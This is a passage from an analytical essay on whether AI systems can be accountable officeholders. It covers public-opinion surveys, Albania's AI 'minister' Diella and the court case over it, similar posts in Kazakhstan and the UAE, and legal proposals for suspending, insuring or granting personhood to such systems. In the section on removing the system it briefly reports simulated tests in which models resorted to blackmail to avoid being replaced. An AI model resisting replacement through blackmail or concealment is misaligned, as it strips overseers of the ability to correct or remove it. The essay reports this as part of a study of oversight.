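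People in both countries preferred AI as an assistant to AI as a replacement, but even the assistant scored below the midpoint of 3. Nearly four in five Britons gave the lowest possible score to AI or robots making the decisions. The averages exclude people who skipped a question or answered "don't know", about a quarter of the British sample, so they largely leave out people without a firm opinion.

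These surveys are about replacing elected politicians, whereas an AI central banker would replace an unelected official. A person might reject an AI member of parliament because she would lose her vote, but accept an AI bank regulator. The closest evidence on unelected posts comes from the same team's research on civil servants' work. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found that people in the UK and Japan were fairly open to AI handling routine administrative tasks, but less so when decisions were complex or discretionary, and most technocrats' decisions are both.

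Some surveys report much more support. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, about half of Europeans approved of replacing some members of parliament with AI. Support ranged from roughly 45 percent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 percent in Spain. König points out that the question combined cutting the number of members with giving their seats to an AI, so some people may simply have wanted a smaller parliament.

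People may also accept AI that shares power with politicians. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of participants approved of giving AI 25 percent of the weight in a decision and politicians 75 percent. If the weights worked like votes, the AI would decide the outcome whenever neither side had two thirds of the politicians. It is unclear how many participants realised this.

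Familiarity with AI has not necessarily made people more accepting of its decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after chatbots became popular. The share of answers that rated a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 percent. In both surveys, acceptance was lowest for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a prisoner.

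### Whether missing accountability is the reason

People could object to AI officeholders because nobody can hold them to account, because they expect bad decisions, or because they dislike AI in general. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tried to test the role of accountability directly. They start from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully supervise. They identify three risks in handing government work to AI:

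- **Assessability:** people may be unable to understand how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency:** the government may lose the expertise it would need to take the task back.
- **Contestability:** people may have no effective way to challenge a decision.

Dependency is closely related to removability, because a parliament cannot really dismiss a system if nobody else can do its work. Contestability gives the people affected something like a forum, and assessability resembles answerability.

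In the study, 1,201 people in the UK each read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare benefits and bail. Each description was randomly chosen to cover either the current work of human officials or a future in which AI did routine tasks and brought benefits. Some AI versions also included a paragraph about one of the three risks. After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt people were losing control over government decisions.

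| Version | Average sense of losing control |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, and a warning about assessability | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, and a warning about dependency | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, and a warning about contestability | 5.36 |

When participants read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also felt less in control. Each warning lowered trust below the level for human officials, and between 66 and 71 percent of the participants who read one wanted the state to use less AI.

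Describing AI with its benefits raised the loss-of-control score by 0.36, and adding a warning raised it by roughly another 0.9. This fits the view that people object to AI when nobody can assess, challenge or undo its decisions. But the three warnings had almost the same effect, and a similar paragraph about high costs or power cuts might have done as much. Wuttke and colleagues did not test an unrelated piece of bad news, so they cannot separate a concern for accountability from a general reaction to criticism.

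No participants in the experiment read about a human official with the same faults as the AI. Human decisions can also be hard to understand and challenge, as many people found when they received a Robodebt letter. Participants might have felt just as powerless if they had read about a human official who could not be dismissed or questioned. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike unaccountable AI, but not that they dislike it more than an unaccountable human.

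In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (*Big Data & Society*), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described an AI system that calculates a welfare payment, which staff then confirm. They varied who would answer for mistakes (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operate it) and who would question them (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each of the 978 Chinese participants rated three of the nine combinations for fairness, acceptance and trust.

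Participants trusted the arrangement more when a human gave the account than when the AI did, but only by about 0.1 of a point on a seven-point scale, too little to matter much in practice. (The article's abstract uses "account holders" for this result, which would mean the questioners, but the tests concern those who give the account.) Officials scored about 0.3 of a point above developers. Participants preferred citizens to both political leaders and experts as questioners, again by small margins.

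The differences may be small because nothing goes wrong in the story and a human confirms the payment. They may also be small because people care little about who gives the account, as long as somebody does. Wang and colleagues suggest that people would care more after a real failure. Their findings may not apply to democracies, since people who can vote political leaders out see them differently.

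Other research also suggests that safeguards matter to the public. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2024 survey in Portugal, in which transparency and strong regulation mattered most for trust in government AI. Pickering and colleagues describe an experiment by Horvath and others, in which Britons preferred public services with AI when the systems were accurate and transparent and people could appeal. Support fell when private companies were involved. This is a problem for proposals to hold developers accountable for an AI officeholder, because the public seems to prefer that officials be accountable.

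Some opposition has little to do with accountability. In König's German survey, optimism about AI outside politics was by far the best predictor of support for AI in public administration and as an adviser to politicians. Pickering and colleagues found that age, education, political views and similar traits explained 10 percent of the variation in British support for AI assistance. Adding three questions about AI, such as whether it scared respondents, raised this to 27 percent. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* also emphasises perceived risk, and notes that scepticism depends on which task a government delegates.

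In Germany, general optimism about AI mattered less, and people's ideas about democracy mattered more, when the question was whether AI should replace politicians. König found less support for replacing them among people who valued a variety of political views and the continuing ability to contest decisions. He found more among people who thought that citizens could leave politics to professional politicians, or that governments should deliver whatever people currently want. This is some evidence that people who care about being able to challenge those in power are warier of AI rulers, but König combined variety and contestation in one measure, so either could explain the result.

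### Support for rule by human experts

The argument against AI officeholders contrasts them with human technocrats, so it matters whether the public accepts human technocrats. König summarises studies by the political scientist Eri Bertsou and co-authors. Bertsou and Pastorella found that in 2008 a majority viewed decision-making by experts positively in 19 of the 27 EU countries, with national figures ranging from 20 to 90 percent. Bertsou and Caramani surveyed nine European democracies and found that people on average scored above the midpoint of a scale of support for expert decision-makers.

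These figures are much higher than those for AI making political decisions, but the questions, years and countries differ. Strong supporters of expert rule are also less common than the averages suggest. In the nine-country study, the share of citizens with a distinctly technocratic outlook ranged from 6.5 percent in Germany to 19 percent in Greece.

Bertsou later found that people favour experts to design or carry out policies, but not to make the decisions. The pattern for AI is similar, since the public seems to want both experts and machines to contribute knowledge while someone else decides. If so, many people do not accept the premise that human technocrats may hold decision-making power because they are accountable. They may tolerate central bankers without having thought about it, or see setting interest rates as part of carrying out a policy that elected politicians have chosen.

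König found no reliable link between support for rule by experts and support for rule by AI, although both promise decisions based on knowledge. He suggests that people who support experts have human experts in mind. These people may value human experts for their accountability, but they may also value them for their professional training, their judgement or simply being human. König did not ask respondents about these reasons.

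Performance may explain less of the gap in acceptance between AI and human experts than one would expect. Pickering and colleagues cite research by Haesevoets and others, in which people trusted AI almost as much as human experts to deliver efficient results. British respondents still strongly preferred that AI advise and a human official make the final decision. If people expect similar results from both, something else must explain the gap, and accountability is a plausible candidate. Starke and Lünich's participants did expect worse results from AI, but they were comparing it with politicians.

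### Imagined and real experience of AI authority

Nearly all these studies, like the experiments on blame, give people only minutes to judge an imagined situation, whereas the public would form its judgement over months. In a real debate over an AI regulator, people would also learn things that a short scenario leaves out, such as who stood to profit.

A vignette also leaves out details that readers fill in. One participant who reads that "an AI system decides" may assume that nobody can switch it off, while another may assume that the minister can do so at any time, so they would be rating different arrangements. Participants may also disbelieve what they read. Researchers can state that a system is as accurate as a human, but a participant who has seen a chatbot make mistakes may discount the claim.

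In an experiment published in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2026, Margalit and Raviv tested whether direct experience with an AI boss changes people's views on AI in public policy. They hired more than 1,500 workers and assigned each one's tasks through either a human manager or an algorithm. They also varied whether the assignment was good or bad, and surveyed the workers three times. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, having an AI boss significantly affected the workers' job satisfaction and performance but did not change those views.

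Information did change those views, even when it contradicted a worker's earlier opinion or her own experience. This partly supports the use of vignettes, because if people form opinions about government AI from what they read, a short text imitates that process fairly well. It also suggests that opinions change easily, so a survey taken before a public campaign could be a poor guide to opinion afterwards. However, a paid task involves only a mild form of authority, and having an algorithm stop her benefits might well change a person's mind.

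Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, employed 382 people in a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft, under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40 percent, yet workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not decline. The paper attributes this to a muted emotional reaction.

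That kind of acceptance would be a problem for accountability. The light monitoring of officials that Mansbridge describes depends on citizens reporting wrongdoing, and people who feel little anger at a machine may not complain. An AI officeholder could then become popular partly because fewer people held it to account.

Elections offer rare evidence of how people act, beyond what they say in surveys. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, a candidate campaigning as an "AI mayor" won thousands of votes in 2018. By 2022 the figure had fallen to 516, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. The novelty may have worn off, and voters may have rejected the candidate for reasons unrelated to AI. Nobody has held a comparable vote on an appointed post, and Albania's AI minister did not stand for election.

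### An experiment that could answer the question

None of these studies varies removability, liability or appointment for human and AI officials side by side, and no published experiment seems to have done so. An American survey from the summer of 2024 came closest to doing so for appointment. Researchers asked about 2,500 people whether they would support AI setting the Fed's interest rate. The experiment relied on the fact that Trump first appointed Jerome Powell as chair and Biden later reappointed him, and the researchers expected people to favour AI when the other party controlled the Fed. This design could show whether people like a human official less because of who chose him, but it does not vary whether an elected body chose the AI system or whether anyone could remove it.

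A fuller experiment could describe a bank regulator and draw each feature at random:

| Feature | Version with the feature | Version without it |
|---|---|---|
| Removability | Parliament can end the appointment by a vote | Nobody can end it for 14 years |
| Appointment | Parliament chose the regulator | The agency chose the regulator |
| Liability | A court can order the human regulator, or the AI's developer, to pay damages | Nobody pays damages |
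| Answerability | The regulator answers a committee's questions every month | The regulator publishes decisions without reasons |

Half of the descriptions would be of a human and half of an AI system with the same record. Participants would say whether they accepted each regulator. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these were the percentages who did:

| | With the features | Without them |
|---|---|---|
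| Human | 60 | 45 |
| AI system | 50 | 35 |

If the gap were 25 points when people imagined an accountable human and an unaccountable machine, and 10 points when both had the same accountability features, accountability would explain 15 points. The remaining 10 would reflect something else, such as a preference for human judgement.

If the features raised support for humans but left support for the AI at 35, the public would be rejecting the substitutes. This would support the claim that nothing can replace what the AI lacks. If the features made no difference to either, accountability would not be what makes human technocrats acceptable to the public, however important it is in political theory.

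The sample would have to be fairly large, because the key question is whether a feature helps a human more than a machine. If 2,000 people each rated four regulators, there would be 8,000 ratings. For any one feature, about 2,000 would fall into each combination of human or machine, with or without. Treating the ratings as independent, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect is:

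2.8 × 2 × √(0.25 / 2,000) ≈ 0.063

That is about 6 percentage points. With 1,000 people it would be about 9 points, so a smaller experiment might wrongly suggest that the features work equally well for both.

Researchers should also ask participants what they already believe about human officials. Many people may not know how long a Fed governor's term is, or how rarely the US Senate removes a federal judge. A randomly chosen half of participants could read these facts before giving their views. If support for human technocrats were much lower in that half, part of their advantage over AI would come from people overestimating how accountable they are.

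## Reports on AI systems given official posts

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to call an AI system a minister, giving a system named Diella the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cure for corruption in public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. For more than a year, Albanians have had, at least in name, the kind of official that respondents in the surveys had to imagine.

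Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal through which Albanians use public services. An Albanian Government page about Diella reports 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents bearing its digital seal by September 2025. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible" with Diella in the new post.

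### What the decrees did

The post rests on two presidential decrees, identified in Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Decree 331 of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama as prime minister, and its second article also made him responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister of AI. Decree 333, three days later, appointed the cabinet and repeated the assignment. Diella was not among the 16 members listed and gained no legal status or powers from either decree.

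Parliament approved the government on 18 September. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave Diella the floor during the session, explaining that the decree made it part of his own responsibilities. Two large screens then showed a video in which the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members walked out.

The government had recorded the video in advance, so nobody could question the avatar about it. When Warsh went before Congress, members could at least interrupt him and notice what he avoided. Albania's parliament could question only Rama about Diella, and he would have had to answer whether or not the avatar had spoken. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar drew the opposition into debating it instead of the government's programme.

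### Whether a minister must be a human being

DW reads Article 100 of Albania's constitution as requiring every cabinet member to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a program. A minister has to deliberate, vote, and bear moral and political responsibility. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens in a way no algorithm can be.

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party took the decrees to the Constitutional Court. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, and had given the prime minister a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or the law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority, without deciding whether an AI system may be a minister. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints the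 court's announcement, which considers three routes by which the court could have heard the case:

- **Reviewing general rules.** The decrees concern one person, the prime minister, and lay down no general rules.
- **Settling disputes between branches of government.** The 39 members were not a party to any such dispute, and it did not directly affect their own powers.
- **Checking whether an official is eligible for office.** There was no actual constitutional official to check.

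The court published its full reasons on 9 November, describing Diella as a program with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's finding that Diella is also not a ministry, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. The opposition lost the case, although the court agreed with much of what the opposition had said about Diella.

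Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the main question, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that they refused to treat the title as only a matter of image. A third judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped at its first reason, since its wider reasoning might make similar cases harder to bring later.

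The dissenters have a point about the title. Under the majority's reasoning, a government may call a program a minister as long as no decree makes it one. The government's page still describes Diella as minister of state, and citizens could easily conclude that responsibility has moved to the machine.

The court's majority held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power, and an institution may not use technology as an excuse. Radio Nacional reports that the court also wants a clear legal framework, human supervision, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. If later courts follow these principles, Albania cannot have an AI officeholder in the full sense, because every decision would legally belong to a human official or a public body.

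### What Diella has done so far

A year after the appointment, Diella's part in public tenders had barely begun. Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications had only just been drafted, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The Constitutional Court's description of Diella as a tool for processing tender data apparently referred to its planned role.

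The closest Diella has come to an official act is putting its seal on documents, and the count of those documents ends in the month it was promoted. Sealing a routine certificate also takes much less judgement than choosing between two construction companies. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW in October 2025 that Diella was "just a chatbot", and in February 2026 he still saw no public evidence that it made decisions on its own.

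According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama told the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that Albania created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. The claim about access is plausible, given how many people had used the assistant, but the claim about accountability depended mostly on work that Diella had not yet started.

In November Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would focus on a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also said that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen, and anyone with concerns could follow it and check it manually. This sounds like a sensible retreat from the promise that a machine alone would make tenders trustworthy.

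The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs Diella. It also manages the government's databases and IT systems. ABC Color reports that AKSHI used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the "minister" has no building, staff or budget. EUISS (2025), a commentary from the European Union's institute for security studies, found several signs of this reliance on American companies but no official document confirming it.

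The government has repeatedly said that Diella works under human supervision and that elected officials make the decisions. EUISS objects that the system would still make countless small decisions about which information to show and in what order. If forty companies bid for a contract and the official reads only the five bids that Diella ranks highest, Diella has in effect rejected the other thirty-five, even though a human signs the contract.

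### The investigation and the lawsuit

In December 2025 Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime ordered measures, including house arrest, against senior AKSHI officials. Anti-corruption prosecutors suspect the officials of taking bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. Mirlinda Karçanaj, the agency's director general, was among those under house arrest. The prosecutors also charged two businessmen whose technology companies worked with the agency, and police in France arrested one of them in July 2026. The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

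These are allegations, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for wrongdoing. However, the people suspected of rigging tenders ran the agency that was building Diella to prevent tender-rigging. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. The known evidence doesn't establish this, since the agency's managers could have been corrupt without anyone having created Diella to hide the corruption.

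Anila Bisha, an actor, learned about the new minister from the live broadcast of the cabinet's presentation. The avatar had her face and voice. According to her court filing, she had signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed their use for the e-Albania assistant for one year. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that Bisha is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama, and the private company that helped produce the avatar for €1 million in moral damages. She also asked the Administrative Court to suspend the use of her image and voice until it rules, and the court scheduled a hearing on that request for 23 February 2026. The government says her claim has no basis.

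Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, sees the case mainly as a matter of personal data, because Albanian law protects a person's image and voice against use beyond an agreed purpose. The list of defendants is more relevant to accountability, because it shows that someone who believes a virtual minister has wronged her sues the people and organisations behind it.

### Who held the five features

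| Feature | Who held it in Diella's case |
|---|---|
| Removability | Rama could withdraw the system, and parliament could vote out his government |
| Personal liability | Only the humans and organisations behind the system |
| Shared stake | Rama, through his reputation |
| Blame absorption | Rama, whom the decrees made responsible |
| Appointment by elected bodies | Rama, while Diella entered government only as one of his responsibilities |

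Rama can have Diella switched off whenever he likes, but he also has the most to lose from admitting that the project has failed. Human ministers in Albania can lose their posts against the government's wishes. The special court suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister, in a corruption case, and Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Court left her suspension in force. The Constitutional Court held that the rules on eligibility for office do not apply to Diella, so opponents would have to challenge the program on other grounds, as Bisha did when she tried to stop the use of her face.

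Liability is less clear than it appears in the table. The decrees make Rama responsible for Diella's establishment and functioning, but ABC Color reports that the government never named anyone legally responsible for its decisions. Under the court's general principle, responsibility would seem to fall on whichever body the law puts in charge of a tender. An official there could then be liable for relying on a ranking she had no way to check, a position close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

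Diella has no stake of its own in the results, although its speech to parliament seems inconsistent about this. In one line the avatar claimed to have no personal ambitions or interests. In another, which Koha used as its headline, it complained that being called unconstitutional had hurt it. Bisha does have a stake, which she never agreed to. People have addressed her in public as "Minister Diella" for months, and she told Shehu that she sometimes feared what her double would say. If the system recommends a disastrous contract, some of the public's anger may fall on her, although she has no control over the system.

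Parliament's vote gave Diella a short link to the voters, through a prime minister who answers to parliament, but it did little to help members judge the system. By October 2025 the government had released no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people who supervised it, so members had less to go on than senators who examine a nominee's career.

### Posts in Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates

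Kazakhstan went further than Albania, at least formally. In 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which manages the state's holdings in many of the country's largest companies, announced that an AI system called SKAI would be a voting member of its board. Company directors normally owe their company duties of care and loyalty, and the company or its shareholders can sue them for a breach. With SKAI, those duties can in practice fall only on the human directors and the government, which owns the fund.

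That works well enough unless the AI system casts the deciding vote. Suppose eight human directors split four to four over buying a mine, and the AI system votes in favour. If the purchase turns out badly, the four humans who supported it can be questioned and perhaps sued, but each can truthfully say that the board would not have bought the mine on human votes alone. The deciding vote came from a member that owes no enforceable duties. The government could avoid this by counting the AI system's vote only when a majority of the human directors agree with it, but the vote would then never change a result.

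The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Since it has no vote, the ministers remain responsible for what they decide on its advice, and it is a tool in the sense used here despite its seat. The comparison with elected government is also weaker in the Emirates, because no elected parliament chooses the human ministers or can dismiss them.

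Both descriptions come from the governments that created the posts. Albania's experience shows that an announcement is poor evidence of how a system works in practice, and governments also have reasons to exaggerate. EUISS called Diella's purpose largely symbolic. In February 2026, the project was chosen from more than 1,500 entries for a government innovation award at a summit in Dubai.

Three posts of this kind therefore provide some evidence about law but very little about acceptance or performance. In response to a legal challenge, Albania's Constitutional Court placed all responsibility with humans, and other courts may well do the same. But nobody knows how Albanians would react to a wrong decision by Diella, because no tender decision by Diella is on record. Programs like Robodebt, which had no title, face or seat in parliament but whose decisions took effect on their own, are better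 examples of machines that already hold public power. In Albania, the first useful evidence might come when a losing bidder challenges a contract that Diella or Gjoni helped to award.

### Whether an AI official can be bribed

The best argument for Diella is that a program does not want money or promotion and has no relatives seeking contracts, so a briber has nothing to offer it. The avatar's speech promised decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption.

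The argument deserves more weight in Albania than in a country with little corruption, because a citizen who has had to bribe a clerk may reasonably prefer a machine, even an unaccountable one. EUISS reports that one in four Albanians who used public services admitted paying a bribe in the previous twelve months. Albania scored 42 out of 100 on Transparency International's 2024 index of perceived corruption, ranking 80th of 180 countries.

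The usual reply is that someone still controls the machine. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that an AI system will only be as reliable as the people who manage it. A corrupt administrator could change its instructions or the data it uses. She could also write a tender's requirements so that only the favoured company meets them, and the system would then pick that company even if no one had tampered with it.

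Whether a machine reduces corruption then depends on who can alter it. Suppose 200 officials each handle an equal share of tenders, and 5 percent of them are corrupt. About 5 percent of tenders are at risk. Now suppose one AI system handles them all, and any of five administrators can secretly alter it. If each has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is:

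1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The chance that every tender is at risk is now 23 percent. If a change needs the agreement of two particular people, such as a programmer and an outside auditor, the chance falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, which is far better than the 200 officials managed. But this assumes that one person is no more likely to be corrupt if the other is. Prosecutors describe a network around AKSHI that included agency managers and businessmen, and they suspect a deputy police chief of protecting it. In such a network, requiring two people to agree may be little safer than requiring one.

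Supporters of AI officeholders have a good case only where the people who check the system are independent of those who run it. Rama's promise that losing bidders may inspect every page of the process would help, since they have a strong motive to find cheating and no reason to protect the agency. It would not help much against requirements written to suit one company, unless bidders could also challenge the requirements.

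One defence of human technocrats is that they can be dismissed, and the threat of dismissal, like a bribe, works only on an official who wants something. A program that cannot be bribed therefore cannot be deterred either. Any penalties have to fall on its administrators, who are also the people a dishonest bidder would try to bribe.

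## Legal and institutional proposals for making an AI officeholder answerable

Most proposals for AI officeholders put the penalties on the agency that deploys the system, the company that supplies it, or a named official who answers for it. Some go further and copy human accountability by giving the system itself a term of office, its own money or a confirmation vote. These proposals can be compared using an invented example, in which a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 100,000 applications a year and the decisions take effect without an official's approval.

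### Removing the system

A government can switch off an AI system in minutes, but it is harder to decide who may do so and for what reasons. If the minister can do it whenever she dislikes a decision, the system has no more independence than US regulators have had since *Slaughter*. If she must first prove cause, a faulty system could stay in its post for as long as Lisa Cook has kept hers since Trump first tried to dismiss her. In that time, the system at the benefits agency would make about 125,000 more decisions.

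One solution is to separate suspension from removal. An auditor, a court or the head of the agency could suspend the system immediately for 30 days and publish the reasons, while only a vote in parliament could remove it permanently. Suspending the system could require much weaker evidence than suspending a human official, because suspension can ruin a person's career but does no comparable harm to a program unless it has interests of its own.

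Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, criticises governments that rely on a human reviewer at the end of the process, because the designers have by then fixed the system's goals and trade-offs. He proposes deciding in advance on limits that trigger a review when performance declines, and on automatic pauses when results fall outside an expected range.

At the benefits agency, human examiners could decide 400 randomly chosen cases again each month. If the system is normally wrong in 0.5 percent of cases, they will find two errors on average. If eight errors triggered an automatic pause, a system with that error rate would be paused in about one month out of 900, while a system whose error rate had risen to 3 percent would be paused in the first month about nine times in ten.

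Examiners can recheck benefit decisions and count the mistakes because they can usually tell who is entitled to benefits. Nobody can do the same with 400 interest-rate decisions. An AI central banker would need a looser condition, such as New Zealand's inflation target, and its supporters could make the same excuses if it missed the target.

A fixed term would deal with failures that no trigger covers. The appointment would lapse after, say, two years unless parliament voted to renew it, so the system's supporters would have to find a majority. Parliament could also order the agency to restore an earlier version with a better record, which is impossible with a human official. But an older version may not reflect changes in the law, and the agency can restore it only if the supplier has kept a copy.

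The strongest objection to all of these arrangements is that the government may come to depend on the supplier. Suppose the system decides about 100,000 cases a year. If a caseworker decides five cases a day for 220 days a year, replacing it would take about 91 caseworkers. If the agency had kept only ten, a vote against renewal would leave almost nine in ten applicants waiting. Members of parliament would know this, and the supplier could raise its price.

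The agency could protect itself by permanently assigning a fifth of the cases to humans. That would take about 18 caseworkers, who could train others in an emergency and whose decisions could be compared with the system's. The contract could also require the supplier to deposit a working copy of the model with the government. Both safeguards would cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so they would be tempting to cut.

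Another objection is that removal may not deter a machine. Removal could still deter the supplier, which would lose the contract. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* lists other purposes of sanctions, including taking a faulty system out of operation and correcting it.

An AI officeholder that feared removal might be worse than one that was indifferent to it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in simulated tests, models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Human officials also hide mistakes to keep their jobs, and an indifferent AI would have one less reason to hide its mistakes.

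### Paying for wrongful decisions

Under strict liability, the agency would pay for harm that its system wrongly caused even if nobody had been careless. Victims would not have to prove what an official knew, a requirement that makes misfeasance claims so difficult, and they could be compensated despite the responsibility gap. The law could also require insurance, as it does for cars. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victims of an accident that the car causes, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

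New European Union product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that its manufacturer was careless. The rules cover death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses, so someone who lost a benefit or a job because of an AI official's decision would usually have to rely on a different law.

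At the benefits agency, the expected cost of compensation is simple to calculate. Suppose 0.5 percent of the decisions are wrong and harm someone, and the average loss is $2,000:

- Wrongful decisions: 100,000 × 0.005 = 500 a year
- Expected claims: 500 × $2,000 = $1 million a year, or $10 for each decision

If an insurer adds 30 percent for its costs and profit, the premium is $1.3 million, or $13 per decision.

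The estimate assumes that errors happen separately. Human caseworkers make different mistakes, which tend to average out, but one faulty update can affect every case an AI system handles. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that an update raises the rate of wrongful decisions to 20 percent. That would produce 20,000 claims worth $40 million, and the expected cost would rise to:

0.98 × $1 million + 0.02 × $40 million = $1.78 million a year

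The insurer would also need access to $40 million for the bad year. If it limited its cover to $10 million, the government or the victims would have to bear the remaining $30 million. Compulsory insurance therefore works best for ordinary errors, and the government would probably have to back it for rare, large failures.

Liability also gives the agency and its supplier a reason to improve the system, but only up to a point. Halving the ordinary error rate would save $500,000 a year in claims. If the improvement cost $800,000 a year, it would be cheaper to keep harming the 250 people it would protect and compensate them. An economist might accept that result, since the improvement costs more than the harm it prevents. The $500,000 figure assumes that everyone with a valid claim makes one. If only one victim in five does, the improvement saves just $100,000 in claims, and the supplier could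 ignore errors well worth fixing.

Someone who is wrongly refused a benefit would get $2,000 from this scheme, and perhaps the benefit as well. She would not learn why the system refused her or whether it would do so again next year. She might never claim, because without reasons she may not realise the decision was wrong. Insurance can replace the compensation that personal liability is supposed to provide, but it works well only if the system is also answerable for its decisions.

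### Giving the system a legal personality

Some proposals would make the AI system itself legally liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The system would own money, and victims could sue it, much as they can sue a company.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this idea with two older legal devices. In Roman law, a slave owner could give a slave a fund to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. In maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a debt when its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies. An AI agent could similarly hold registered capital or insurance, and a court could seize its money or withdraw its right to operate.

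Bryson, Diamantis and Grant rejected legal personality for AI in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They argue that people would find it hard to hold an electronic person accountable for violating their rights, and that earlier legal fictions of this kind led to abuse. The main danger is that the system would shield its makers from liability. If a supplier gave the benefits system a fund of $5 million and the faulty update caused $40 million in losses, the 20,000 victims would receive $250 each for losses averaging $2,000, while the supplier kept its profits.

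Governments have also used a separate legal person in this way. In 1985 the International Tin Council, which Britain and other governments had set up to support the price of tin, could not pay its debts. Britain's highest court held in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person and that its member states did not have to pay those debts. The council's creditors later settled for part of what they were owed.

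Supporters could require a larger fund or let courts pursue the supplier when the fund runs out. But if the supplier has to cover the losses anyway, it is unclear what the system's legal personality adds. The comparison with ships is strongest for AI agents whose owners are unknown or dead, but an AI officeholder always has an identifiable deployer because a public body appointed it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* summarises a different argument for letting AI systems own property, made by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein. A system with property has something to lose, so the threat of a fine can deter it. This works only if the system cares about its property, and its developer could change whether it does. Caring about property would presumably also make an AI official open to bribes, which would undermine the best argument for Diella, that a program has no use for them.

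American states have started to rule out personhood for AI. Idaho was the first to pass a law denying it, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising it.

### Giving someone a stake in the results

An AI official has no career or personal finances at stake, but its developer can train it to pursue the public's interests. Santoro wants governments to define what a system may optimise. For example, a traffic system might have to balance efficiency with fair treatment of different neighbourhoods.

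He illustrates the risk with an invented city that puts traffic, energy, policing and its budget under one AI platform. The platform sends more investment to neighbourhoods that already perform well and more police to areas with more recorded incidents, where the extra officers record still more. Every step follows from the approved goals, yet no official can fully explain the overall result.

A training objective is a poor substitute for a shared stake, because the system loses nothing when its decisions turn out badly. The objective does more to raise *p*, the probability that an official shares the public's aims. It can therefore partly replace the careful selection of officials, but some person or company must still bear a loss when things go wrong.

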